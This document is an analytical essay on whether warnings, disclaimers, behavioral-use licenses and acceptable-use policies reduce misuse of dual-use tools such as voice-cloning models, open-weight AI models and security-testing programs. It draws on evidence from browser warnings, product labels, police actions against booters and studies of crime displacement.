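# Do warnings, disclaimers and use licenses reduce misuse of dual-use tools?

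## Warnings, disclaimers, licenses and policies: what each asks of the user

A dual-use tool serves legitimate purposes, but people can also use it to cause serious harm. Examples include programs that probe a company's network for weaknesses and AI models that imitate voices or write software. Their makers often release them with a warning on the download page, a notice that the maker accepts no responsibility, a license that forbids certain uses, or a policy that every customer must agree to. The term "attached restriction" covers all such text, whether it discourages a use or forbids it.

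Some people think warnings, disclaimers, licenses and policies reduce misuse. Others think they don't reduce it and only settle in advance who will be blamed. The answer probably depends on the case, because these texts differ in what they require of users and in what happens to someone who ignores them. Makers also differ in how much they can see of how their tools are used.

### Voice cloning, released three ways

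Software that imitates a human voice can narrate an audiobook or impersonate a victim's daughter in a fraudulent phone call. Companies release such software in several ways, and the warnings, disclaimers, licenses and policies that accompany it vary with the form of release.

Microsoft released *VibeVoice* as a free download on August 25, 2025. It generates up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. On the project page, Microsoft warns that people can misuse synthetic speech for impersonation, fraud and disinformation, tells users to obey the law, and describes the model as intended "for research and development purposes only". Eleven days after the release, Microsoft wrote that it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent, and it removed the text-to-speech code. Copies remained elsewhere, including one on the model-sharing site Hugging Face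 that still carries Microsoft's safety notes. Those notes include a commitment to update the repository if the team hears of undesired behavior, although this repository belongs to another user.

Microsoft also sells voice cloning, but on quite different terms. Its *Limited Access* rules require customers for its custom neural voice to register, keep to the uses Microsoft approves, and warrant (promise with legal effect) that the speaker has given explicit written permission. SRILAKSHMI C (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, confirmed in May 2026 that the company still reviews requests and grants access manually, typically within one to two weeks. Checking who a user is and what they need the tool for before giving access is called vetting. Makers of downloadable software can also vet buyers, as Fortra does for Cobalt Strike, a penetration-testing tool (software that imitates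 an attacker so that an organization can test its own defenses).

ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), last updated on October 9, 2026, applies to everyone who uses the company's hosted voice service. Even a failed attempt to break the rules counts as a violation. ElevenLabs may remove content, suspend or close an account, and report a user to law enforcement; the user may appeal. People who believe that someone has used their voice without consent can submit a form.

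### What the four kinds of text ask

A warning is a description of a danger and a request to take care, and it is not binding. Someone who ignores Microsoft's warning about impersonation may well break a law against fraud, but any penalty would come from the state.

A disclaimer is a statement denying the maker's responsibility for certain uses or results. Strictly speaking, it does not require users to do or avoid anything, so they cannot disobey it. It matters when someone who has been harmed wants to sue, and even then its effect depends on local liability rules.

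A behavioral-use clause is a license term that forbids particular uses, such as harassment or making malware, as a condition of permission to use the work. The most familiar software licenses, such as MIT and Apache, do not restrict how people use what they download, as McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*. A responsible AI license (RAIL) does, and the volunteer group Responsible AI Licenses adds that the restrictions must also bind anyone who uses a derivative. If a user breaches the clause, the licensor can try to withdraw permission or sue, but only if it learns of the breach and can find the user.

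An acceptable-use policy (AUP) is a developer's list of forbidden uses, made binding through its terms of service or model license. According to Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), these policies also authorize the developer to punish violators, for instance by limiting their queries or banning their accounts. Klyman contrasts them with model cards, the information sheets that developers publish with a model, which may list "out-of-scope" uses but are not enforceable contracts.

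These policies vary widely in how much they require of users. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct prohibitions among them. OpenAI's policy for its services included 46. OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY* for gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download, is two sentences long and requires only that users comply with applicable law. One likely reason is that OpenAI would have gained little from a longer list, since it has no account to close when someone runs the model on their own computer.

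Developers also train models to refuse requests that their policies forbid. Klyman distinguishes such measures from AUPs because they govern the model's behavior, while an AUP governs the user's. This matters when weighing evidence, because when a hosted model refuses a request for malware, the drop in misuse may be due entirely to the refusal rather than to the policy that the user clicked through.

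### Open-weight and hosted release

An open-weight model is an AI model that people can run on their own machines after downloading its trained parameters, or weights. A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can observe, refuse or cut off use.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a list of five properties that set open weights apart. Broader access, greater customizability and the ability to run the model locally explain the appeal of such models. The other two properties reduce the developer's control, since it can neither rescind access nor monitor use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that "determined attackers" could retrain the models to get past their refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. By contrast, a developer that finds a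 hazard in a hosted model can patch or withdraw it. The larger of the two OpenAI models is downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

In Senate testimony, Ahmed (2024) explained that Resemble AI's hosted voice-cloning service required users to record set sentences in their own voice, and that the company blocked the clone if the recording did not match the other clips. The disclaimer for the company's downloadable model, *Chatterbox TTS*, is "Don't use this model to do bad things". Visitors must share contact information before downloading, which lets the company reach them but not see how they use the model.

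After an open release, companies other than the developer can still have some control over how a model is used. OpenAI notes that outside providers host its open-weight models, and a hosting provider can monitor its own customers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies distribution platforms and downstream deployers as the main remaining points for identity checks and usage monitoring. The developer's text may therefore be most useful to a company that the developer has never dealt with.

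### Four ways text could reduce misuse

Text can inform people who would otherwise do harm by mistake. For example, a student may try a security tool on a stranger's website without knowing that this is a crime, or a hobbyist may publish a cloned voice without thinking to label it. A sentence that supplies the missing fact could prevent the harm, but only if the person reads, understands and believes it, and did not already know the fact.

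Text can also affect people who learn nothing from it, by reminding them of a norm and removing an excuse. Resemble AI's line about "bad things" contains no information. If it has an effect, it is because someone reads it when tempted to misuse the tool and can no longer pretend that nobody would mind. Microsoft goes further by requiring customers to warrant that the speaker gave permission, so a customer without permission has to lie rather than just not ask.

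A threat of detection or punishment appeals to the user's self-interest. LFIMap's *Disclaimer*, the notice for a small security-testing program, mentions "severe penalties" for breaking computer crime laws. Its developers cannot impose these penalties, and nothing in the notice suggests that they can see who is using the program. ElevenLabs can back its threat because it controls users' accounts. A maker can also give a threat some force after distributing the software. The makers of Cobalt Strike, for example, put identifiers into the licensed product's output so that investigators can trace that output to the customer.

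The remaining way text can reduce misuse is by giving the maker or a third party grounds to act, which does not require the misuser to read it. A provider can close an account for breaking a published rule and point to the rule when the customer complains. A hosting platform can take down a modified model by citing the original license. Text reduces misuse in this way only if somebody enforces it.

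### Careless, wavering and determined users

People who misuse a tool may be careless, determined or wavering. Careless users cause harm without meaning to. Determined users have decided to cause harm and will work to get round obstacles. Wavering users fall between the two. They know or suspect that what they have in mind is wrong but have not decided whether to do it. McDuff and colleagues write of "negligent or malicious uses", which leaves out this important middle group. A teenager who is curious whether a classmate's voice would fool a teacher is probably wavering. The labels describe a person's state at the time of the act, and the same teenager may be determined a week later.

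The table shows what each route could do for each group. These expectations are based on how the routes work, and evidence may prove them wrong.

| What the text does | Careless | Wavering | Determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Could prevent the harm, if read | Little effect, unless they misjudge the harm or the law | None |
| Reminds of a norm, removes excuses | Some effect, by prompting a second look | Strongest case | Little or none |
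| Threatens detection or punishment | Little effect on people who do not see themselves as offenders | Could tip the decision, if detection seems likely | May bring more caution or a change of tool |
| Gives grounds to act | Can stop a repetition | Can stop a repetition, and makes threats believable | Can interrupt them on a hosted service; rarely reaches a private copy |

Stopping determined users depends almost entirely on whether someone can act against them, and therefore on how the tool is released. Even a successful ban may only send them elsewhere, an effect known as displacement. In a complaint about the voice company Speechify, the Consumer Federation of America alleges that letting users certify their own right to a voice provides "no meaningful protection" against unauthorized cloning. That is surely right about fraudsters, since a person ready to steal money will also lie on a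 form. It is less obviously right about a wavering teenager, who may think about whether a classmate agreed only when asked to certify it.

### The rival view: text that moves the blame

Many lawyers and critics of the industry would find this scheme too generous. They would say makers attach such text mainly to place blame and legal liability on the user, and that any good it does is incidental.

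Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined the terms of 86 AI tools. In 75 of them, the user must indemnify the provider, meaning cover its losses if a third party brings a claim. In 64 of those 75, breaking any of the terms can trigger that duty. Only two of the 86 sets of terms commit the provider to indemnifying users against copyright claims over the system's output. Most of the terms also attribute promises to users, such as that they own what they upload. Newman and Sawicki argue that these promises do not correspond to any real statement by a consumer and are best understood as efforts to shift liability. Their argument concerns copyright, but if any breach of the terms can trigger the duty to indemnify, breaking the rules on misuse could trigger it too.

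In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the consumer terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All six make the user solely responsible for keeping inputs and outputs within the rules, although the provider built the model that produces the outputs. None offers guidance on how to do this. That is perhaps the strongest evidence for the rival view, because a company that wrote its terms to prevent mistakes would presumably explain how to avoid them. Pandit and colleagues also cite the use of the chatbot Grok to produce child sexual abuse material, after which the company X repeated that only users are responsible for outputs.

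Still, this kind of evidence is relevant to why companies write the text and what legal effect it has, and it does not measure what users do after seeing it. The six agreements place responsibility on users, but they also allow the provider to suspend or terminate the account of anyone who breaks the rules.

The two purposes can be closely linked, as in the disclaimer proposed for sqlmap, a free program that finds and exploits weaknesses in the databases behind websites. In May 2011 its developer Miroslav Stampar told the project's mailing list that, judging by the latest headlines, the situation seemed "out of control", and proposed showing a disclaimer when the program started. Stampar wanted to tell users that they were grown-ups and responsible for what they did with the tool. Chris O. (2011), in *Legal disclaimer*, welcomed the idea but doubted that the developers would be held responsible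 with or without it, and corrected "mutual consistency" in Stampar's draft to "mutual consent".

The notice now appears each time the program runs. The draft's wording was that attacking web servers without consent "can be considered as an illegal activity"; in the current version, it "is illegal". A beginner could learn something from that. In the notice, the developers also deny all liability for misuse. Their whole answer in sqlmap's *Frequently Asked Questions* to angry people whose sites have been attacked with the program is a copy of the notice, which is the clearest example of the rival view.

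The sentence between the warning and the denial of liability makes it "the end user's responsibility" to obey the law. A wavering user who reads it at the start of a run is reminded of a duty and loses an excuse, while an injured website owner learns from it that the developers expect somebody else to pay. Stampar plainly meant to put responsibility on the user, but his motive doesn't show how many users, over fifteen years of seeing the notice, stopped to ask whether they had consent.

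## How to tell whether a restriction reduced misuse

The effect of sqlmap's notice is the difference between the misuse that occurred over its fifteen years of use and the misuse that would have occurred if the same people had used the same program over those years without the notice. Nobody can observe this second scenario, called the counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it from other evidence.

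Arguments about restrictions often fail to compare the misuse that occurred with what would have occurred without the restriction. Misuse that occurs despite a warning doesn't show that the warning failed, because there might have been more without it. If few people misuse a restricted tool, the reason may be that it attracted few people who wanted to.

### Adoption, agreement, misuse and total harm

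People who disagree about whether restrictions work often mean different outcomes. The easiest to count is adoption, meaning how many makers attach a restriction to their tools. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had a license, and 12.1% of those licenses contained behavioral-use clauses. These figures measure what developers do, and McDuff and colleagues report that tools for tracking whether users follow the clauses are "severely lacking". A program that scans code can find a licensed component inside a product, but it is much worse at detecting what people do with the product.

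Agreement is the number of users who accept the text, usually by clicking a button. A provider can log every click, and the log may be useful in a lawsuit, but it doesn't show what the user did next.

Misuse of the tool and total harm by any means are closer to what most people care about, but a restriction can change one much more than the other. In December 2022 police seized 48 "booters", websites that sell attacks which knock a victim offline by flooding the connection with data, though their operators say they are for testing servers. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the sites returned, typically within a day, but with 80–90% less traffic than before. By that measure the operation worked well, but worldwide attacks fell by only 20–40% and recovered within about six weeks, probably because new booters took over the business or customers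 found other methods.

### How counts mislead

Much misuse is hidden, especially when people run a tool on their own machines. Public databases of AI incidents contain only what somebody noticed and chose to publish, and people rarely report successful prevention. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogs publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, and the sources for 390 of its 487 records contain no information about how any safeguard performed.

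Even a count of visible incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much the tool is used, and how often use causes harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates these factors and tries to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. One public database yielded two such cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 figure came from twelve entries. Six were individual cases and three were safety tests, so nearly all of the increase must come from the other three, which summarize many cases. One of those three is based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

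Mengesha and colleagues recommend dividing harm by exposure and suggest that safeguards are working if use grows while harm per use falls. Such a fall is weak evidence that an attached restriction works. If a voice-cloning service gains a million audiobook narrators, misuse per user will fall even if nobody has read the policy.

Changes in detection can affect the number of reports more than any change in misuse does. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports of suspected child sexual abuse material. Its count of reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes about 1.1 million of the 2025 reports to Amazon, which had scanned material collected for training its models. Amazon later had people review those reports, found that 99.60% were false positives,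 and retracted them. Stanford CIS, a research center on internet law, noted that neither press coverage nor NCMEC had explained what the number for early 2025 meant. If an image-model developer had adopted a stricter policy in January 2025, a chart of these reports would have seemed to show a twentyfold increase in misuse after the change.

A restriction can itself raise the number of misuse reports. A company that publishes a policy and opens a complaint form on the same day will receive more complaints than before.

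Comparisons between tools with and without restrictions are subject to selection bias. A cautious developer who writes a long policy probably also filters training data and trains the model to refuse harmful requests, so the model would look safer even if the policy had no effect. The bias can also make restrictions look less effective than they are, because developers have the most reason to write them for tools they expect people to abuse.

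Finally, several measures often begin at once. The booter operation included arrests, search advertisements and fake booters run by British police. It also took place just before Christmas, and Vu and colleagues found that attacks had fallen at Christmas 2021 without such an operation in two of their four datasets. They therefore treat the measured fall as an upper limit on the police's effect.

### Ranking the designs

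Evaluators in other fields rank studies by how well they estimate what would have happened without the intervention. What Works Growth's *Guide to scoring evidence using the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale* (2016), written for reviews of economic policy, gives randomized trials the top score of 5. Studies that exploit an accident of timing or eligibility score 3 or 4, depending on the method, and before-and-after comparisons score 2 or less. The scale is for studies that estimate an effect, so compliance audits and case reports should rank below all of these.

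| Design | What it compares | What it can show about a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Users who see the text by chance with users who don't | Its effect on whatever the researchers can observe afterward |
| Natural experiment | People affected by a change with similar people who were not | Its effect, if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend |
| Before-and-after count | Misuse before the change with misuse after it | That something changed |
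| Compliance audit | What a rule requires with what a platform or user does | Whether the restriction is in place, or how often people break it |
| Case report | Nothing | That a kind of misuse, or a successful intervention, is possible |

A hosted service could run a trial by showing a warning to a random half of its new customers and comparing how often each half breaks the rules. Researchers have run similar trials on people who broke into decoy computers. The developer of a downloadable model could assign warnings at random just as easily, but can't see what users do afterward. Even on a hosted service, a trial will miss misuse by customers who read the warning and go elsewhere.

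Natural experiments study changes that were made for reasons other than research. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, which presents a framework from two British research funders, recommends considering them where a trial is not appropriate or feasible. The best example here again involves booters. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booter attacks that the attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stayed flat during the campaign while attacks on other countries kept rising, and that the apparent effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped. Without the figures for other countries, there would be nothing to compare the British count with.

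AI developers sometimes unintentionally create similar opportunities to study a restriction's effect when they change a model's license. The developer of the image model Stable Diffusion first released it under a license with behavioral-use clauses, switched to an open-source license, and then went back. Researchers could compare misuse before and after each switch, but a developer may alter the model when it changes the license, and copies under the earlier terms remain in circulation.

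Before-and-after counts, such as those of Cobalt Strike servers, are common because they are easy to make. They are most persuasive when the change is sudden and large, nothing else that could explain it happened at the time, and the counting method stayed the same.

Compliance audits are easily mistaken for tests of effectiveness. Civitai, a website for sharing AI image models, displays a notice on some requests for images of real people, saying that only non-sexual and non-commercial use is permitted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) has a section on the notice's "effectiveness", which reports the share of deepfake requests on which the notice appeared. This figure is useful because a notice can't influence anyone who never sees it, but it doesn't show whether anyone withdrew a request.

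The ranking applies to study designs, and a study with a strong design can still measure the wrong outcome. We would learn more about misuse from a careful natural experiment that counts attacks than from a randomized trial that counts only clicks on "I agree."

### Where deterred users go

Criminologists have found that locks, street redesign and police patrols mostly do not just displace crime. Skeptics often assume the equivalent for tools, that a person who can't misuse one will simply pick up another. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarizes a review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects. The evaluators checked for displacement 572 times and observed it in 26% of those checks. In 27%, they observed that crime also fell where the project had not intervened, which is called diffusion of benefits. Thirteen of the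 studies had enough data to compare the gains with any crime that moved to nearby places, and on average the gains were larger.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects more displacement when offenders are highly motivated, know of alternatives, and have suitable ones close by. Opportunists are more likely to give up than career criminals, who tend to look for another opportunity. A casual shoplifter, for example, won't travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has installed better security.

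The 26% figure is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of crime displaced, so it doesn't show that 26% of deterred AI misuse returns by other routes. Only 49 of the 572 checks looked for a change of method, the closest equivalent to switching software. Offenders may also move to places where no one is collecting data. Distance protects the second supermarket but hardly matters online, where a quick search turns up another voice-cloning program. Displacement among determined software users is probably well above what the crime studies suggest, though a curious teenager may still lose interest.

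When a restriction pushes people to a substitute, harm from the substitute can cancel the gain or exceed it. In August 2010 the maker of the painkiller OxyContin changed the pill to make it harder to abuse. Evans, Lieber and Power, in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that heroin deaths began climbing the next month, and climbed faster where heroin had been easier to get. A heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented. Powell and Pacula found that, over a longer period, the move to illegal markets increased the overall overdose rate. The case is an imperfect guide to software, because few people who misuse software are driven by anything like addiction.

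There is less evidence on AI tools. According to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), about 5,000 models that imitate real people reportedly moved to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them. An earlier survey for the same paper had flagged 33,804 such models on Civitai. These numbers don't show what share of the misuse moved, because any number of people can use one surviving copy.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied a better-documented change. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. A week later, one of the largest known websites for such deepfakes closed. For three other sites, the researchers estimated how active the deepfake forum would have been without these events, using a weighted mix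 of the site's other pornographic forums chosen to match the deepfake forum's earlier activity. On one site, the deepfake forum received about 737 more posts a week than estimated.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret this as displacement, and they may well be right. But they did not follow individual users from the closed site, so it is hard to tell migration from growth in demand. They also cannot separate the bill's effect from the closure's, and on that first site the increase began in March, around the time of a British online-safety deadline. They found no evidence that the three sites were taking material down, so the study provides little evidence of what an enforced ban would do.

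### A formula for the net effect

These pieces fit into a simple formula:

**R = sum over groups of s × e × (1 − d)**

R is the fraction by which a restriction reduces total harm. For each group of misusers, s is its share of the harm the tool would cause without the restriction, e is the fraction of the group deterred from using this tool for harm, and d is the fraction of those deterred who do the same harm by other means. The formula assumes that people within a group cause about equal harm.

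The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works. They use the careless, wavering and determined users described earlier.

| Group | s | e | d | Reduction in misuse of this tool (s × e) | Reduction in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Wavering | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Determined | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| All | 1.00 | | | 18.0% | 16.1% |

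Who misuses a tool can matter more than how well the warning is written. If the text and each group's response to it stayed the same, but determined users caused 90% of the harm, careless users 7% and wavering users 3%, the reduction in total harm would drop to about 3.6%. Wording twice as effective with every group would raise that to about 7.2%, still less than half of what the original wording achieved with the first mix of users.

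Displacement barely affects the result for a warning in this example, because the warning deters so few determined users. It matters much more for account bans. Suppose a hosted service with the first mix of users shuts out 60% of its determined misusers. That alone would remove 30% of the misuse on the service, but with d at 0.9 it would reduce total harm by only 3%. If those who left did more damage with their new tool, as happened with OxyContin, this part of the sum could be negative.

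The number s is probably the hardest to find, because it is a share of harm and because determined users hide. A survey might find that nine out of ten people who misuse a voice-cloning program are careless hobbyists, but one fraud ring among the rest could still cause most of the harm.

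## Whether ordinary users read and follow warnings and terms

The fraction of misusers whom a restriction deters (*e* in the formula) is easier to study than their share of the harm, at least among careless or wavering people. Psychologists, marketing researchers and software companies have spent more than forty years measuring how people respond to warnings. Very little of that work concerns dual-use tools. Most of it is about cigarettes, household chemicals and web browsers, where the warning protects the person who reads it.

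### Where a warning can fail

Suppose a student downloads a program that finds weaknesses in websites, and a notice on the project page says that testing a site without its owner's permission is illegal. The notice affects what the student does only if the student sees it, reads it, understands whose permission is needed, believes that it applies to a quick test on a friend's online shop, and then either asks the friend or drops the idea.

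Each step has a pass rate, the share of people reaching it who get through. Multiplying the rates gives the share who get through every step. The rates below are invented, and the two columns give them for the same sentence shown in two places.

| Step | On the project page | On a full screen before the first run |
|---|---|---|
| Notices it | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Reads it | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Understands it | 0.80 | 0.80 |
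| Believes it applies | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Acts on it | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Reaches the end** | **5.6%** | **18.6%** |

About 94 people in 100 drop out, although none of the rates in the first column looks disastrous. Even if four in five people passed each step, only a third would reach the end. Moving the notice more than triples its effect here, even though the wording stays the same. The true effect would be smaller than either total, because some people who reach the end would have asked permission anyway.

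### Warnings on products

At least three analyses have pooled experiments on warnings across many kinds of product. Cox, Wogalter and colleagues (1997), in *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?*, combined 15 studies and found that warnings make people behave more safely, although results varied widely between studies. Argo and Main (2004) pooled 39 papers and analyzed attention, comprehension, recall, judgment and behavior separately. The largest of the three, in Purmehdi's *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (2016), covers 66 papers and 33,243 participants. Purmehdi and co-authors also published it as a journal article, *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017).

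Purmehdi distinguishes warnings about safe use, such as "wear gloves", from warnings to use less of a product or stop using it, such as those on cigarettes. The table gives the average effect of each kind as a correlation, where 0 means no effect.

| Outcome | Safe use | Cut down or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | .35 | .32 |
| Comprehension | .29 | .37 |
| Recall | .32 | .31 |
| Judgment | .21 | .22 |
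| Behavior | .39 | .18 |

The two kinds of warning have similar effects in every row but the last, where the correlations are .39 and .18. If half the participants in an experiment saw a warning and half of all participants behaved safely, a correlation of .39 would mean that about 70% of those who saw the warning behaved safely, compared with 30% of those who didn't. A correlation of .18 would mean 59% and 41%.

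Those numbers are probably too high to apply to software. Purmehdi counted some opinions and plans as behavior, including intentions to buy or smoke and ratings of how well a label would encourage other people to quit. People often don't do what they intend to do. Results also vary so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from a moderate backfire to a very large benefit.

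Purmehdi offers several reasons why safe-use warnings work better. A chemical burn is immediate and easy to believe in, whereas cancer is distant and uncertain. People who put on gloves can also finish what they were doing, while following a smoking warning means quitting. The smoking warning may also make people feel judged. Purmehdi suggests rewriting some warnings accordingly. For example, a label on a sugary drink could show how long a run it takes to burn off the drink instead of warning about diabetes.

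Most warnings against misuse, like those on cigarettes, are instructions to give up an activity. A user without consent would have to abandon the project to follow "Do not clone a voice without consent." A maker could instead explain how to record a speaker's permission or label a clip as synthetic, so the user could still make something. This may be the most useful result here for makers worried about careless users.

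Complying with a warning also has to take little effort. In an experiment that Wogalter and colleagues reported in 1989, a sign warning that a door was broken had almost no effect on people about to use it unless there was another door a few feet away. The maker of a security tool can offer a similarly easy alternative by linking the notice to a practice website that anyone may legally attack. A curious student can then try the program at once, without first finding a website owner who will give permission.

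Placing a warning in a more noticeable location had an average effect of .32 in Purmehdi's analysis, and improving its content had an effect of .25. Pictures that aroused fear had an effect of .23, but pictures that merely attracted attention had almost none. The largest figure, .49, was for warnings that people had already encountered in advertising, though it comes from only six results. Having other people present also helped, but this influence is missing when someone tries out a voice-cloning program alone at home. In one experiment, compliance changed when a confederate of the researchers sat silently in the room.

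Newer work on sugary drinks is broadly in line with this. Grummon and colleagues pooled 23 experiments with more than 16,000 people and concluded that warnings could deter consumption.

The American College of Cardiology's *Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings and Smoking Behavior* (2016) describes a trial that randomly assigned 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina to four weeks of cigarette packs with either pictures of smoking-related harm or the usual text warnings. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for at least a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group. Because both groups saw warnings, the trial did not measure how much a warning helps compared with none.

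In a later trial in San Diego, smokers who used graphic packs for three months had a lower opinion of their cigarettes but did not smoke less. The trial recruited only daily smokers who were not ready to quit, which may explain the different result.

### Browser warnings and what redesign achieved

The closest evidence to software tools comes from web browsers, and there is much more of it. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million real warnings. Some warnings concerned sites that spread malicious software (malware) or impersonated other sites to steal passwords (phishing). Others appeared when the browser could not confirm that a connection was secure. The table shows how often users continued despite the warning.

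| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Insecure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These users were already opening a page, so most of those who turned back presumably did so because of the warning. The figures are therefore unusually good estimates of the warnings' effect, even without a control group. They also show users heeding warnings far more often than in earlier laboratory research. In one laboratory study, between 55% and 100% of participants ignored insecure-connection warnings, depending on the browser and the site. When other researchers repeated the study, more than 40% of their participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

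A browser warning fills the screen and interrupts the user, which helps ensure that it is noticed. Users can usually leave the page with little inconvenience, and warnings about malware or phishing are almost always right. Warnings about insecure connections are less reliable, since a badly configured website can trigger them without any attack, and users seem to learn this. Among Chrome's connection warnings, users dismissed the most common type 81.8% of the time and a rarer type, for expired certificates, 57.4% of the time.

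Whether people believe a warning also depends on what they think they already know. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues) found that users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had not visited before, but responded unpredictably to warnings about sites they had. A penetration tester who has used a program safely for years may also respond unpredictably to its warnings.

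Technical skill doesn't seem to make people more careful. Among Firefox users, 34.8% of those on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, dismissed phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% of those on Windows. Linux offers no special protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt found the same tendency for several other warnings, but not all. They inferred skill from people's software instead of testing it. Still, most users of security tools and downloadable AI models are technical, so it would be unwise to expect them to heed warnings more than the public does.

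Google later redesigned Chrome's insecure-connection warning after a field experiment in which it assigned users of pre-release versions to different designs (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015, *Improving SSL Warnings*). The old warning used terms such as "security credentials" and presented continuing and turning back as equal choices. The new one used short, plain sentences, had a bright blue button that led back to safety, and put the option to continue behind a small link labeled "Advanced".

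| Version | Users who turned back |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design | 58.3% |

Improving the text alone barely changed how often users obeyed the warning, while the button and the hidden link nearly doubled the rate. After Google released the new version to everyone, the share of warnings that users obeyed rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% four months later, so novelty can't explain much of the gain.

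The new warning did not make people understand the danger. Felt and colleagues asked survey respondents whether someone who ignored it while checking email risked getting malware or having a hacker read the email. Only 49.2% chose the right answer, about what guessing would produce, compared with 37.7% for the old text. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) later surveyed over 6,000 people who had just seen a real warning, and still described comprehension and adherence as problems to solve.

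So the chain of steps doesn't quite describe how people behave. They can skip the middle steps and do the safe thing because it is the obvious button to press. For a dual-use tool, that suggests changing the program as well as the notice. A voice-cloning program could label its output as synthetic by default. Many careless users would then label their clips without thinking about it. Determined users would quickly find the setting that turns the label off, and they could delete the feature from a downloadable program.

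Some of the additional users who turned back may have opened the page in another browser. Felt and colleagues could not count them, although they saw no complaints from users who could not find how to proceed.

### Habituation

People respond less to a stimulus as it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. It happens without any decision, as when people stop hearing a refrigerator. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply the second time a warning appeared, and fell further after that. Polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance, held people's attention for longer.

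Because the brain scans alone could not prove that people behave less safely, *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) also included a three-week field experiment with warnings about the permissions that apps request. Users followed standard warnings much less often as the weeks passed, while adherence to changing warnings fell more slowly and remained high. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), from the BYU Marriott School of Business at the researchers' university, put the benefit of varying the warning at 20 percent.

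Browser data fit this account. Akhawe and Felt found that nearly half of those who clicked through a Chrome connection warning did so within 1.5 seconds, and that people dismissed the most frequent type of warning fastest. Purmehdi, however, found no evidence that product warnings as a whole had lost their effect over forty years, and no clear effect of how often people saw them. The two results may be compatible, because a smoker who sees a label now and then has far less exposure than someone who gets the same pop-up ten times a day, and the product studies measured frequency inconsistently.

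A professional tester may see sqlmap's startup notice thousands of times and probably stops reading it within the first week. This hardly matters if the tester has permission to test the target. Any effect the notice has on a beginner comes mostly from the first few times it appears. A maker who wants users to keep paying attention would do better to show a notice rarely, when something has changed, such as the first time someone enters a new target.

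### Terms that few people open

Far fewer people read online terms than obey browser warnings. Newman and Sawicki examined 86 generative AI tools, all of which came with terms, and cite a finding that only 0.2% of internet users in a large sample opened such terms. That finding comes from *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), who tracked visits by 48,154 people a month to the websites of 90 software companies. One or two shoppers in every thousand opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part.

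People who open the terms rarely learn much from them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 university students to join a social network that did not exist. Almost three quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick sign-up option. Average reading time was 73 seconds for the policy, which should have taken around half an hour, and 51 seconds for the terms of service. Nearly everyone agreed to the terms, and 98% missed two clauses, one requiring users to hand over their first-born child as payment and another about sharing their data with employers and the US National Security Agency.

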